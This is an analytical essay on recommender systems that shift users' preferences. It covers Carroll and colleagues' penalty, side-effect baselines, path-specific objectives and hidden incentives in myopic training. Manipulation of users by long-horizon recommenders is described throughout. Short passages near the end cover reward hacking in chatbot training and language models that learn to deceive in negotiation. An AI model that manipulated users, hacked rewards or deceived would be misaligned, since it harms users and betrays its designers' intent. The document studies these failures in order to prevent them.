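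D is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense. Such a distance is never negative, is zero only between identical things, and is the same in both directions. D can be negative, and it can be zero for very different preferences, as it is here if the user picks politics and sport equally often. Swapping the two sets of preferences while keeping the same items reverses its sign.

D also misses changes in how much people value items they never pick. Suppose a feed shows only politics, which the user values at 0.9 under both sets of preferences, while their interest in sport has fallen from 0.8 under the safe preferences to 0.1. D is zero, although the user has lost most of their interest in sport. D can't detect such a loss under a narrow feed, which is the kind most likely to cause it.

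D can even improve when a system makes its users jaded. If every item scores 0.2 under the induced preferences and 0.5 under the safe ones, each pick adds −0.3 to D. This can't happen in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, where preferences can change direction but not strength. The reward for engagement would also discourage it during training.

D is more useful as a measure of how much of the user's present satisfaction exists only because their preferences changed. This fits the original worry about systems that make people easier to satisfy. In the simulations, D was 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.70 for the myopic one when measured against natural shifts, and 7.57 and 3.72 when measured against initial preferences. The choice of reference therefore made little difference to how these two recommenders compared. A recommender trained to avoid unsafe shifts scored −0.93 against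 initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues say that a designer could easily substitute another measure. One option is to average the absolute difference in value over the whole catalogue. If the catalogue has equal amounts of politics and sport, this gives 0.4 in the first example and 0.35 for the user who lost interest in sport. But this measure would also count a user's loss of interest in conspiracy videos as a departure.

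### Baselines from research on side effects

Researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to stop AI agents from disrupting their surroundings while doing a task. Carroll and colleagues say that their safe shifts correspond to the baseline in that research, which is the state of the world against which a designer measures the agent's impact. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) treat the baseline and the measure of deviation from it as separate choices. They subtract the deviation, multiplied by a weight, from the agent's reward. Their main measures count either losses alone or changes in both directions, so unlike D they are never negative.

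Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds. The simplest is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three types of penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the diner would otherwise eat it, which is irreversible. The researchers call this interference.

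Using initial preferences as the reference carries the same risk. A teenager may become interested in politics as an election approaches, whatever the feed shows. Each political item the teenager enjoys adds to D, so a recommender penalised for D has an incentive to show less politics and keep the teenager's interests where they were. Over years, most learning and growing up would count as a departure from the reference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

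The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. It avoids interference, since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline can cause another fault, offsetting, in which the agent undoes what it was rewarded for. In their second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under several of the penalties the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

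Natural preference shifts resemble the inaction baseline, except that the system shows random slates instead of doing nothing. Suppose a feed has led someone to love Spanish films, which random slates would not have done. Every Spanish film they enjoy adds to D, so the system can reduce its penalty by letting the interest lapse. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, notes that offsetting can also arise when an agent had a large impact before anyone asked it to limit its impact. For example, a platform that adopted the penalty after years of operating without restrictions would have an incentive to move its users back towards the preferences it estimates they would have had.

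Moving back might be good for a user whom the feed had pushed into extremism. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when an agent that opened the front door to go shopping closes it so the wind doesn't knock over a vase. They conclude that existing baselines either allow both desirable and undesirable offsetting or prevent both. To tell the two apart, a recommender would have to know which changes were welcome, and the list of safe shifts was meant to avoid that question.

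The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It passed both the sushi and the vase tests, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it, because it penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction. For a recommender, the designer would start from the user's present preferences and estimate how they would change if the next slate alone were random, without having to reconstruct what the user was like years ago.

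But a stepwise reference would accept every past shift as the new normal. If a system changes a user so that each pick is worth 0.4 more, a reference based on natural preference shifts adds 0.4 to D at every later step. A stepwise reference adds it only once, while the extra engagement continues for as long as the user stays. A long-horizon system would probably still gain from changing the user unless the designer made the penalty very heavy. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for side effects, also warns that the stepwise baseline may encourage inaction when safety requires the agent to act, and describes the choice of baseline for training as unsolved.

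### Random slates as a natural condition

Random slates differ from the ideal that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which the user can attend to everything. A user who sees 100 random slates of ten items from a catalogue of a million sees at most 0.1% of it, so someone with a rare interest may never see an item that matches it. A search box might come closer to the ideal, because it lets people look for what they want.

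A random feed also reflects the platform's catalogue. If 70% of the catalogue is sport, about 70% of the feed will be too, and the user's "natural" preferences will be those of someone who watches mostly sport. Producers fill the catalogue partly in response to the existing algorithm, so that algorithm can influence the reference even when it doesn't choose the slates.

A random feed can still change people's preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, preferences drift under random slates towards a region around 80 degrees on the circle, where users choose more consistently and get more value from what they pick. The long-horizon recommender drives them to a similar region around 270 degrees. Carroll and colleagues warn that higher engagement in the second region doesn't necessarily make it better for users. The same caution applies to the first, which is "natural" only because the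 random recommender leads there.

The effect would be much stronger under the mere-exposure rule that Curmei and colleagues use, because random items would pull everyone towards the average of the catalogue. If each item moves a person's preferences a tenth of the way towards it, only about 12% of the original difference between a politics-lover and a sport-lover would remain, on average, after 20 items. Under this reference, the loss of individual taste would then count as natural.

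Evidence from real users also suggests that random content changes behaviour. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) uses a model to simulate feeds that mix algorithmic and random posts. When 60% of the posts are random, the most toxic users share a different amount of toxic content mainly because their behaviour changes. At 80% or more, the difference is large and arises mainly because their engagement changes. If people lose interest in a mostly random feed, real users given only random slates might soon leave, whereas Carroll and colleagues' simulated users must always pick something.

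Other references may be worse than random slates. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, interests changed far less under the random recommender than under any other, and a policy that ignores the user can't learn to exploit them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which Carroll and colleagues cite on the choice of baseline, gives three ways to estimate how something would develop naturally. A designer can assume a default policy, assume the thing stays at its initial value, or use existing knowledge of how it tends to change. Carroll and colleagues' references use the first two. The third would require forecasting how tastes change with age and circumstances, perhaps from surveys of people who rarely use recommenders. This would avoid the oddities of a random feed, but few platforms have such data.

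### A life without the system

Most people would probably compare users as they are with how they would be if the system didn't exist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, say that anyone who claims an AI system influenced a person must answer "relative to what?" They answer with a policy that always does nothing, which they assume exists for their analysis. But a feed has to show something, and seeing a blank screen isn't the same as never having joined. Lindner and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that nobody deployed, since an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings.

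Research on algorithmic amplification has the same difficulty. Amplification here means how much more widely one algorithm distributes some content than another would. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines it relative to "some other neutral baseline". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, reply in effect that no baseline is universally neutral or correct. They list random feeds, chronological feeds and earlier versions of the recommender as candidates, and advise comparing several algorithms.

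More recent studies use different baselines. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses both a baseline that stays the same across runs and one that varies by run, which is the rate at which a simulated user sees content matching its interests before the algorithm starts to amplify it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, but each test account browses both, so activity on one feed may affect the other.

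*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models random and chronological feeds as separate alternatives, where a chronological feed amounts to a random feed restricted to accounts the user follows. The study has no data on whom users follow, so it treats any account they have recently engaged with as followed. A chronological baseline therefore depends on the user's past choices, which an algorithm may already have influenced.

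Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, provide evidence of this. In 2023 they paid nearly 5,000 active users in the United States to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current political news more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the conservative activist accounts that people followed because of the algorithm and kept following afterwards. People hadn't been randomly assigned their original feeds, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the asymmetry.

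If the effect does persist, removing a recommender today won't show what its users would have preferred without it. Carroll and colleagues use replay to try to estimate those preferences from records that begin when someone joins the platform, but by then other feeds may have shaped that person's tastes for years. Stray and colleagues mention a closer approximation, the 1% of Twitter users who had only ever had a chronological feed, but those users still read posts by people the algorithm had influenced.

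### False alarms and missed harms

Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method, which they intend to be conservative, will penalise some harmless recommenders. A language-learning service that made people love Spanish films would get a high D under either reference, and the designer would then have to investigate and approve it. Such false alarms take up some staff time if D only triggers a review, but if D is a penalty in training, the system learns to avoid the change and nobody gets to consider whether it would have been welcome.

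Measuring D against each of the two references and adding the results is a hedge against either being wrong, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose a user's interest in politics rises from 0.5 to 0.9, exactly as it would have under random slates. D is zero against natural shifts, but each politics item still adds 0.4 against initial preferences, so the system is penalised for a change that is on the safe list. Measuring D against whichever reference is closer would avoid this, but a system could then choose the more convenient one.

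A conservative choice of safe changes can still treat harmful ones as safe. If random slates from a catalogue full of sensational news make people love sensational news, a recommender that does the same will look safe by comparison. Lindner and colleagues point out that penalties on impact assume people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. That is often reasonable for objects such as vases in a room, but less reasonable for preferences, since many people have tastes they would rather not have. Ashton and Franklin object that no method can separate manipulation from welcome influence without knowing what people want their preferences to be. Their objection therefore applies to the references as well as to the changes that designers judge against them.

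## Penalising unsafe shifts during training

If a designer accepts initial preferences and natural shifts as references despite their faults, they can be used to train a recommender as well as to review a finished one. In *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues subtract the distance D from the recommender's reward, so that training favours policies that engage users without moving their preferences far from the references. Other researchers had proposed making recommenders myopic instead. Carroll and colleagues object that this means "artificially stifling" a capable system, and that myopic systems still shift preferences.

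### The penalised objective

Let E be a user's expected total engagement, which is the value of everything they pick by the preferences they have at the time. The same picks have a total value S by the user's starting preferences and N by their natural ones. D is the difference between two valuations of the same picks, so the distance from initial preferences is E − S and the distance from natural shifts is E − N. The penalised objective is

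E − ν₁(E − S) − ν₂(E − N)

where the designer chooses the weights ν₁ and ν₂. Collecting the terms in E gives

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁S + ν₂N

The system therefore maximises a weighted sum of three valuations of what its users pick. If ν₁ + ν₂ is less than 1, dividing the sum by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ doesn't change which policy is best. This gives the form Carroll and colleagues use in training, E + ν₁′S + ν₂′N, where ν₁′ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and ν₂′ = ν₂/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂). Their experiments weight the three valuations equally, so ν₁′ = ν₂′ = 1, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3.

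In the rearranged objective, the penalty reduces the reward for changing people but doesn't always remove it. S and N depend on what the user picks, but not on how much the user now enjoys it. Suppose both references value a politics item at 0.5 and the score is the plain average of the three terms. The item scores 0.5 if the user hasn't changed. If the feed has raised the user's interest to 0.9, it scores (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.63, so the system keeps a third of the gain from changing the user. The penalty is much more effective when the change leads people to pick things they would otherwise have disliked. If both references value the item at −0.5 and the changed user values it at 0.9, it scores −0.03, and the system would have done better to leave the user alone.

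As ν₁ + ν₂ increases, E counts for less in the system's objective. When the sum reaches 1, E drops out, and only the value of the picks under the reference preferences counts. Above 1, E has a negative weight, so the system scores higher when users enjoy the same picks less. A designer should therefore keep the sum at or below 1.

### Computing the penalty

Carroll and colleagues intend to train the recommender on simulated users, so that real people don't encounter half-trained policies. Their Algorithm 3 uses the forecasting networks at every step of a simulated session. The software infers the user's initial preferences from the session so far, forecasts their present preferences, and estimates their natural preferences by replaying the session under the safe policy. The recommender then picks a slate, and the user model simulates the user's choice. The software uses the preference estimates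 and the simulated choice to compute the engagement and penalty for that step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

As printed, Algorithm 3 adds the penalty to the reward, although the objective subtracts it. With the plus sign and natural shifts as the only reference, the system would maximise E + (E − N), or 2E − N, and would get more reward by moving users away from their natural preferences. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the penalised systems in the experiments ended up closer to the references, but anyone who copied the printed algorithm would reward the shifts that Carroll and colleagues meant to penalise.

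### Simulated users worth manipulating

The experiments use the simulated users from the forecasting tests, whose preferences start around 130 degrees on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as the user's preference, 0 if it is at a right angle to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

Under the rule adapted from Bernheim and colleagues, users favour preferences that would make them enjoy the feed they expect, but they give nine times as much weight to how much they would enjoy that feed with their present preferences. They expect future slates to resemble the most common content in the latest one, so a recommender can draw users towards one kind of content by repeatedly showing it.

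The consistency parameter β has peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees, so users' choices are most predictable there. The choice formula gives an average of about 0.74 per pick at 80 degrees and 0.89 at 270 for a slate centred on the user's own preference. A long-horizon system therefore gains by moving users from 130 degrees to 270, although 80 is much closer. Carroll and colleagues designed the setting to reward manipulation, so the experiment can test a penalty against that incentive but can't show how common the incentive is.

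At each step the recommender chose one of six slates, each concentrated around a different direction. None was the even mixture that the random recommender shows, so a penalised system couldn't copy the reference policy. Carroll and colleagues trained every system with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. They used the same code for the myopic systems but gave future rewards no weight. To speed up training, they supplied running estimates of each user's initial, present and natural preferences.

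### Results with the true rule of change

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the recommenders using the true rule for how the simulated users' preferences change. The figures are totals per session, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

| Value of users' picks | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
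| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement and the lowest sum. Its users enjoyed what they picked, but those picks had almost no value under their initial preferences. Its sum was 35% below the unpenalised myopic system's, which was 40% below the penalised long-horizon system's.

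With the penalty in place, the long-horizon system scored well above the myopic one because it could take account of how the current slate would affect later penalties. Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised myopic system's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, because it optimised only the next step's reward. Even so, it did better than the unpenalised myopic system on every measure, including engagement. This is possible because maximising each step's engagement separately doesn't maximise the total. In this simulation, a platform already running a myopic recommender would have lost nothing by adding the penalty, though this may depend on the environment.

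The penalty reduces engagement by about 30% for the long-horizon system, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising against engagement would probably disagree. Engagement is only about 8% lower than with the unpenalised myopic system, so how much a platform would lose depends heavily on what it runs now.

Penalising shifts could also lose less engagement than the simulations suggest, because these simulated users can't leave. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* compares a user who keeps clicking at a fixed rate with one who clicks less and less. The steady clicker keeps benefiting from the content but drifts permanently from their original opinion. The user who clicks less drifts less and eventually stops clicking, which is better in the long run for users who care enough about keeping their original opinion. If many real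 users behave this way, a system that shifts preferences will lose some of its extra engagement over time.

With equal weights, the penalised system was trained to maximise exactly this sum, so its high score mainly shows that training worked. To argue that the penalty also improves the outcome for users, Carroll and colleagues compare plots of how preferences moved and judge that the penalised system's shifts look more desirable. An independent measure, such as the average change in value over the whole catalogue, would be a better test.

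Under the penalised system, users' picks suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their present ones (5.28), and suited their natural preferences least (4.57). The distance from initial preferences was therefore negative (5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93), which suggests that the system was serving its users' old tastes. This pattern would arise if the system kept showing content near 130 degrees while users drifted towards 80. An item at 130 degrees is worth 1 to a user who prefers that direction, but only 0.87 once the user has moved to 100. When the distance is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for showing people what they used to like. Counting negative distances as zero would remove the bonus, but the objective would no longer reduce to a simple weighted sum.

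### Training on the learned user model

Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon systems on users simulated by their learned model, as a real company would have to. They scored all the systems with both the true rule and the model's estimates.

| Long-horizon system | True engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true rule | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true rule | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
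| Unpenalised, trained on learned model | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on learned model | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked well when the systems were trained on the learned model. The penalised system reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one, and its engagement was only about 14% lower. This drop is smaller than the one under the true rule, mostly because the unpenalised system got less engagement when trained on the learned model. Its users' picks were also worth even less by the reference preferences.

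As in the forecasting tests, the estimated scores were higher for the penalised systems than for the unpenalised ones, but the unpenalised systems' scores were too high. For the pair trained on the learned model, the true gap in the sum was 12.16 and the estimated gap was 7.98. Most of the error came from the estimates of natural preferences. The unpenalised system's picks were worth −1.83 by its users' true natural preferences, but the model's estimate was 1.48. A designer relying on that estimate would wrongly conclude that users had moved towards content they would have mildly liked anyway, when they would have disliked it.

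Carroll and colleagues report that the estimates keep the systems in the same order. This holds between each penalised system and its unpenalised counterpart, but the estimates reverse the order of the two penalised systems. The one trained on the true rule was slightly better, at 16.05 against 15.52, but the estimates put it slightly behind, at 14.87 against 15.15. The difference is small, and we would expect this kind of error when the same model is used both to train a system and to score it.

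### Choosing the weights

Carroll and colleagues treat the weights as settings for the designer to tune, and suggest combining several valuations to allow for uncertainty about how much preference change should count. They didn't report results for other weights, but their figures show why the choice matters. If both distances have the same weight ν, a system's score is E minus ν times their sum. That sum is 16.15 for the unpenalised long-horizon system trained on the true rule and −0.22 for the penalised one.

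At ν = 0.1, the unpenalised system scores 5.88 and the penalised one 5.30, so the manipulative policy is better by the designer's objective. At ν = 0.2, the penalised system scores higher, at 5.32 against 4.26. The scores are equal at about ν = 0.135. Below that weight, a designer would spend extra computation on the penalty and could still end up with a policy much like the original. On a real platform, the threshold would depend on how much engagement a shift brings, which nobody knows in advance. A designer could sensibly train systems with several weights and see where the distances fall sharply for a modest loss of engagement. The designer would still have to judge how much engagement is worth giving up.

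Researchers in control theory, the study of how to steer changing systems, have since examined the same kind of trade-off. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 100 people over 30 steps, with a recommender that sometimes, at random, shows them content that differs from their current opinions. Showing more of this content reduces polarisation, but the designer has to find a "sweet spot" that balances this against engagement. The paper calls this kind of randomisation crude and points to methods that optimise polarisation and engagement together.

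One such method, in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), is close to Carroll and colleagues' penalty. The paper models people who hold opinions on several topics and influence one another. Its recommender is rewarded when its recommendations match users' opinions, a stand-in for engagement, and penalised for the squared distance between users' opinions and where those opinions would settle without recommendations. Unlike D, a squared distance is never negative, so this penalty can't become a bonus. Further penalties apply to strong opinions, strong recommendations, differences between what neighbouring users see, and recommendations far from a user's current opinion.

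Mariano and Frasca derive a condition on the weights that guarantees a well-behaved problem. If the weights are the same for all users and topics, and the penalty for recommendations far from a user's opinion is negligible, it reduces to

w_D + w_P > w_E² / (4w_R)

where w_D is the weight on deviation from the baseline, w_P on strong opinions, w_E on engagement and w_R on strong recommendations. With w_E = 2 and w_R = 1, the two penalties on opinions must have a total weight above 1. Doubling the engagement weight to 4 raises that minimum to 4.

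When this condition fails, the recommender that is best by the designer's objective may drive opinions further and further without settling, or there may be no best recommender because another can always score slightly better. Weak penalties can therefore have worse effects than a little extra drift. Carroll and colleagues' simulations can't reveal this problem, because their simulated users' preferences can only change direction. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) likewise warns that poorly chosen parameters can produce undesirable opinion dynamics. These results assume that opinions change according to a simple linear model that the designer knows.

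Mariano and Frasca's later paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), considers only weights that make the problem well behaved and shows how to build the recommender. The best recommender may need to know everyone's opinions to make any single recommendation, so they also design recommenders that use only some users' opinions. They find a trade-off between performance and using less information for each recommendation.

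### Penalising drift or penalising a destination

Mariano and Frasca's penalty on strong opinions, unlike their penalty on deviation, applies however the user came to hold the opinion. A recommender can reduce it by moderating someone who would have been a committed partisan without any recommendations. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) uses a similar objective, with one parameter that sets the trade-off between clicks and a measure of polarisation. The designer also sets how heavily to penalise opinions at each extreme. Such objectives reward a system for changing its users. Many people would welcome less polarisation, but the change would still count as a departure from natural preferences by Carroll and colleagues' measure.

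Another option is to penalise harmful content instead of changes in users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) presents policies that balance the click rate against the consumption of harmful content while users' interests respond to what they see. In film recommendation tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour, these policies did better than the alternatives at raising clicks and limiting harm together. The method can account for a recommender gradually giving people a taste for harmful material. But someone must first decide which material is harmful, a judgement that the list of safe shifts was meant to avoid.

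### How a penalty fails

A system trained with too much weight on initial preferences may keep its users' tastes from changing. The designer can check for this by comparing how much preferences change under the penalised system with how much they change under the random recommender. If tastes would normally change a lot over a year but hardly change under the penalised system, it is probably suppressing ordinary change. The designer might miss this by looking only at engagement figures, since people can keep clicking on familiar things. Shifting weight from initial preferences to natural ones would help if the estimates of natural preferences are good enough.

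A system can also exploit errors in the user model. Training searches for policies that score well with the model, and some of them may do so only because the model underestimates how much they change people. A small trial with real users could reveal this if their choices differed from the predicted ones. But accurate predictions of engagement would not rule it out. For the unpenalised system trained on the learned model, Carroll and colleagues estimated engagement at 6.49, and the true figure was 6.40. The same model was off by more than three points when estimating how highly users' natural preferences would rate those picks, which a real company could not observe.

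The penalty also doesn't discourage changes that D doesn't measure, such as changes in users' interest in items they never pick, their mood or their beliefs about the world. If D stays low while users report more regret or more of them leave, the system may be raising engagement in a way the penalty misses. The designer could add a penalty for whatever has gone wrong, but the system might then raise engagement in another way that isn't penalised.

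Training a chatbot can require adding a long series of penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers want. In one training run on counselling conversations, the researchers had added 13 penalties by step 195. One was for replies that ask several questions at once, and another was for replies that add unnecessary psychological commentary to a person's simple plan. Faults like these are visible in a single reply, but a gradual change in what someone wants may not be, so a similar process could easily miss it.

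A penalty for influence over a conversation therefore has to cover the whole exchange. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), researchers trained language models with PPO, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues used. After each conversation, the model received a reward for succeeding at its task, such as a negotiation, and a penalty for deception. Another language model judged the deception, and the researchers also tracked what the listener came to believe. This is similar in form to rewarding engagement and penalising preference change, but the penalty targets false beliefs. A chatbot that used only true statements to give someone an unwelcome new desire might incur no penalty.

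## Removing the incentive to change preferences

Carroll and colleagues' penalty gives a recommender an incentive to keep its users' preferences close to a reference. A designer could instead choose an objective under which the system gains nothing by changing or preserving preferences. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that this is often preferable, because designers don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The drawback is that the system may still change people's preferences by accident, because training doesn't penalise it for doing so.

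### Drawing an incentive

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that show what affects what. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for what the system chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for what training rewards. All other nodes stand for facts about the world. An arrow into a decision node shows what information the system has when it chooses.

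Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a recommender in this way. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because some posts are more appealing than others, and also indirectly, through the user's opinions:

- posts → clicks
- posts → opinions → clicks

The user's earlier opinions also have a node, with arrows to the user's later opinions and to the software's model of the user, which the software uses when choosing posts.

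Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" with a thought experiment. The user sees the posts that the best policy would show, but has the opinions they would have formed after seeing different posts. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over a quantity exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that quantity, to the utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but their original opinions don't, because posts can't change the past. This holds even though a system that could choose the original opinions would get more clicks.

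The diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, or even that it exists for a particular set of numbers. But if there is no path, the incentive can't exist for any set of numbers. A designer can therefore remove the incentive by breaking the path at either arrow. What people read will always affect their opinions to some extent, so the practical choice is to stop those opinions from affecting the reward.

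### Rewarding the original user's clicks

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive to change users' opinions by replacing real clicks with predicted ones. A separate model predicts whether the user, with their original opinions, would click on each post, and the system earns reward for the predicted clicks. Posts still affect opinions, and opinions still affect real clicks, but real clicks no longer affect the reward. The system still has an incentive to show posts that the user would like given their original opinions.

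The remedy fails if the predictor learns from people whom the feed has already changed. Suppose users click on a conspiracy video mainly after watching five others. A predictor trained on ordinary logs might score that video highly, and the reward would then again include the effect of the first five. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own.

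This objective resembles Carroll and colleagues' penalty with all the weight on initial preferences. But under that penalty the changed user still makes the choices, so posts can still affect the reward by changing the user's preferences. Everitt and colleagues remove this path by also predicting what the original user would choose. Under either objective, a system that runs for years may serve tastes its users no longer have.

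### Cutting one path and keeping the others

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise this idea. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political beliefs may be delicate because people disagree on how to rank them, or because it would be wrong for a company to enforce a ranking. The rest of the world is "robust", and the system may influence it freely. For a recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate and loyalty (how often users come back) as robust. They see nothing wrong with building loyalty through good service.

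The software scores an action by simulating the future twice. In the first simulation, the system takes a default action, and the software records how the user's preferences develop. In the second, the system takes the action being scored, and everything follows from that action except the preferences, which the software sets to the recorded values. Z_a stands for the preferences that follow action a, and ā is the default action. Ordinary training scores a as U(a, Z_a), while the path-specific objective scores it as U(a, Z_ā). Since Z_ā doesn't depend on a, the system can't raise its score by changing the user's preferences, but it can still do so by earning the user's loyalty.

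Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the result with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person in. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the software calculates the reward as though the person had stayed on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way round.

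They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When it did, the agent took the short way, since nobody was blocking it any more. Similarly, a recommender trained like this wouldn't try to make someone love politics, but it would serve that interest once the interest existed. This is welcome if the interest came from an election, but less welcome if the system's own recommendations accidentally created it, because the system then benefits from the accident.

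### Making the system short-sighted

A myopic system should gain nothing from a change in preferences that comes after the click it is rewarded for. Krueger and colleagues tested whether training meant to be myopic works this way.

Their test is a game with two actions. The first earns the learner half a point less now than the second but adds a full point to its next reward, much as a recommender might give up a click today to make the user easier to please tomorrow. Always taking the first action earns 0 points per step and never taking it earns −0.5, so a long-horizon learner should take it. A myopic learner should not, because it ignores the next reward.

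A simple algorithm that counted only immediate reward almost never took the action that gave up immediate reward for a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They used it to tune the learning rate and did not change the reward. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often took the action. Each learner was still myopic, but the selection process was not, because learners that had already given up reward could be collecting the later benefit when they were compared, and their copies spread.

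A company might select for recommenders that change preferences without noticing. If it runs several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it may be keeping the one that changed users' preferences most profitably.

The failure can also occur without selection between learners. A single learner using a myopic version of Q-learning mostly took the costly action in 10 of 30 runs. The algorithm estimates an action's value by averaging the rewards received for it. Because the learner usually repeats its last action, it mostly takes the costly action after having just taken it, when the reward is 0. It mostly takes the other action after having just taken that one, when the reward is −0.5. The averages can therefore make the costly action look as good as the other, although it always earns less at any given step. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting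 conditions to get this result, and without them the learner always behaved myopically. The experiment shows that the failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

The proposed remedy is context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. For a recommender, the copies would be separate groups of users. If a learner gives up some reward to change one group, the next learner gets the benefit. In the game, swapping usually reduced how often learners gave up reward in this way to almost the level of the simple algorithm. The exception was small populations with very frequent replacement, where learners still did so up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented the failures in Q-learning.

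Context swapping didn't help in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who liked their recommendations visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it also caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, so the extra accuracy doesn't explain all of the change. Swapping made no significant difference to how much users' interests changed. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the groups of users drift apart, so that what suits one group no longer suits the next. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add that each learner eventually returns to a group it has already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

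### One user under each objective

An invented example shows how the remedies differ. A system shows a user one post on Monday and one on Tuesday. The user clicks on gardening posts with probability 0.5 and on politics posts with probability 0.3, but seeing a politics post on Monday raises the second probability to 0.9 on Tuesday. The system can also show a misleading headline, but only on Monday. The user clicks on it with probability 0.6, but has a 50% chance of feeling cheated and not coming back on Tuesday. On Tuesday the system shows a gardening or politics post, whichever scores higher on its objective.

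The table gives the score of each Monday post. The path-specific objective uses gardening as the default action. It treats preferences as delicate and the user's return as robust.

| Monday's post | Real clicks over two days | Original user's predicted clicks | Path-specific | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Politics | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Misleading headline | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
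| **Best choice** | Politics | Headline | Gardening | Headline |

The system that maximises real clicks over two days starts with politics, which the user likes least, because doing so makes a click on Tuesday very likely. Politics scores lowest under all three remedies, so each removes the incentive to create the new taste.

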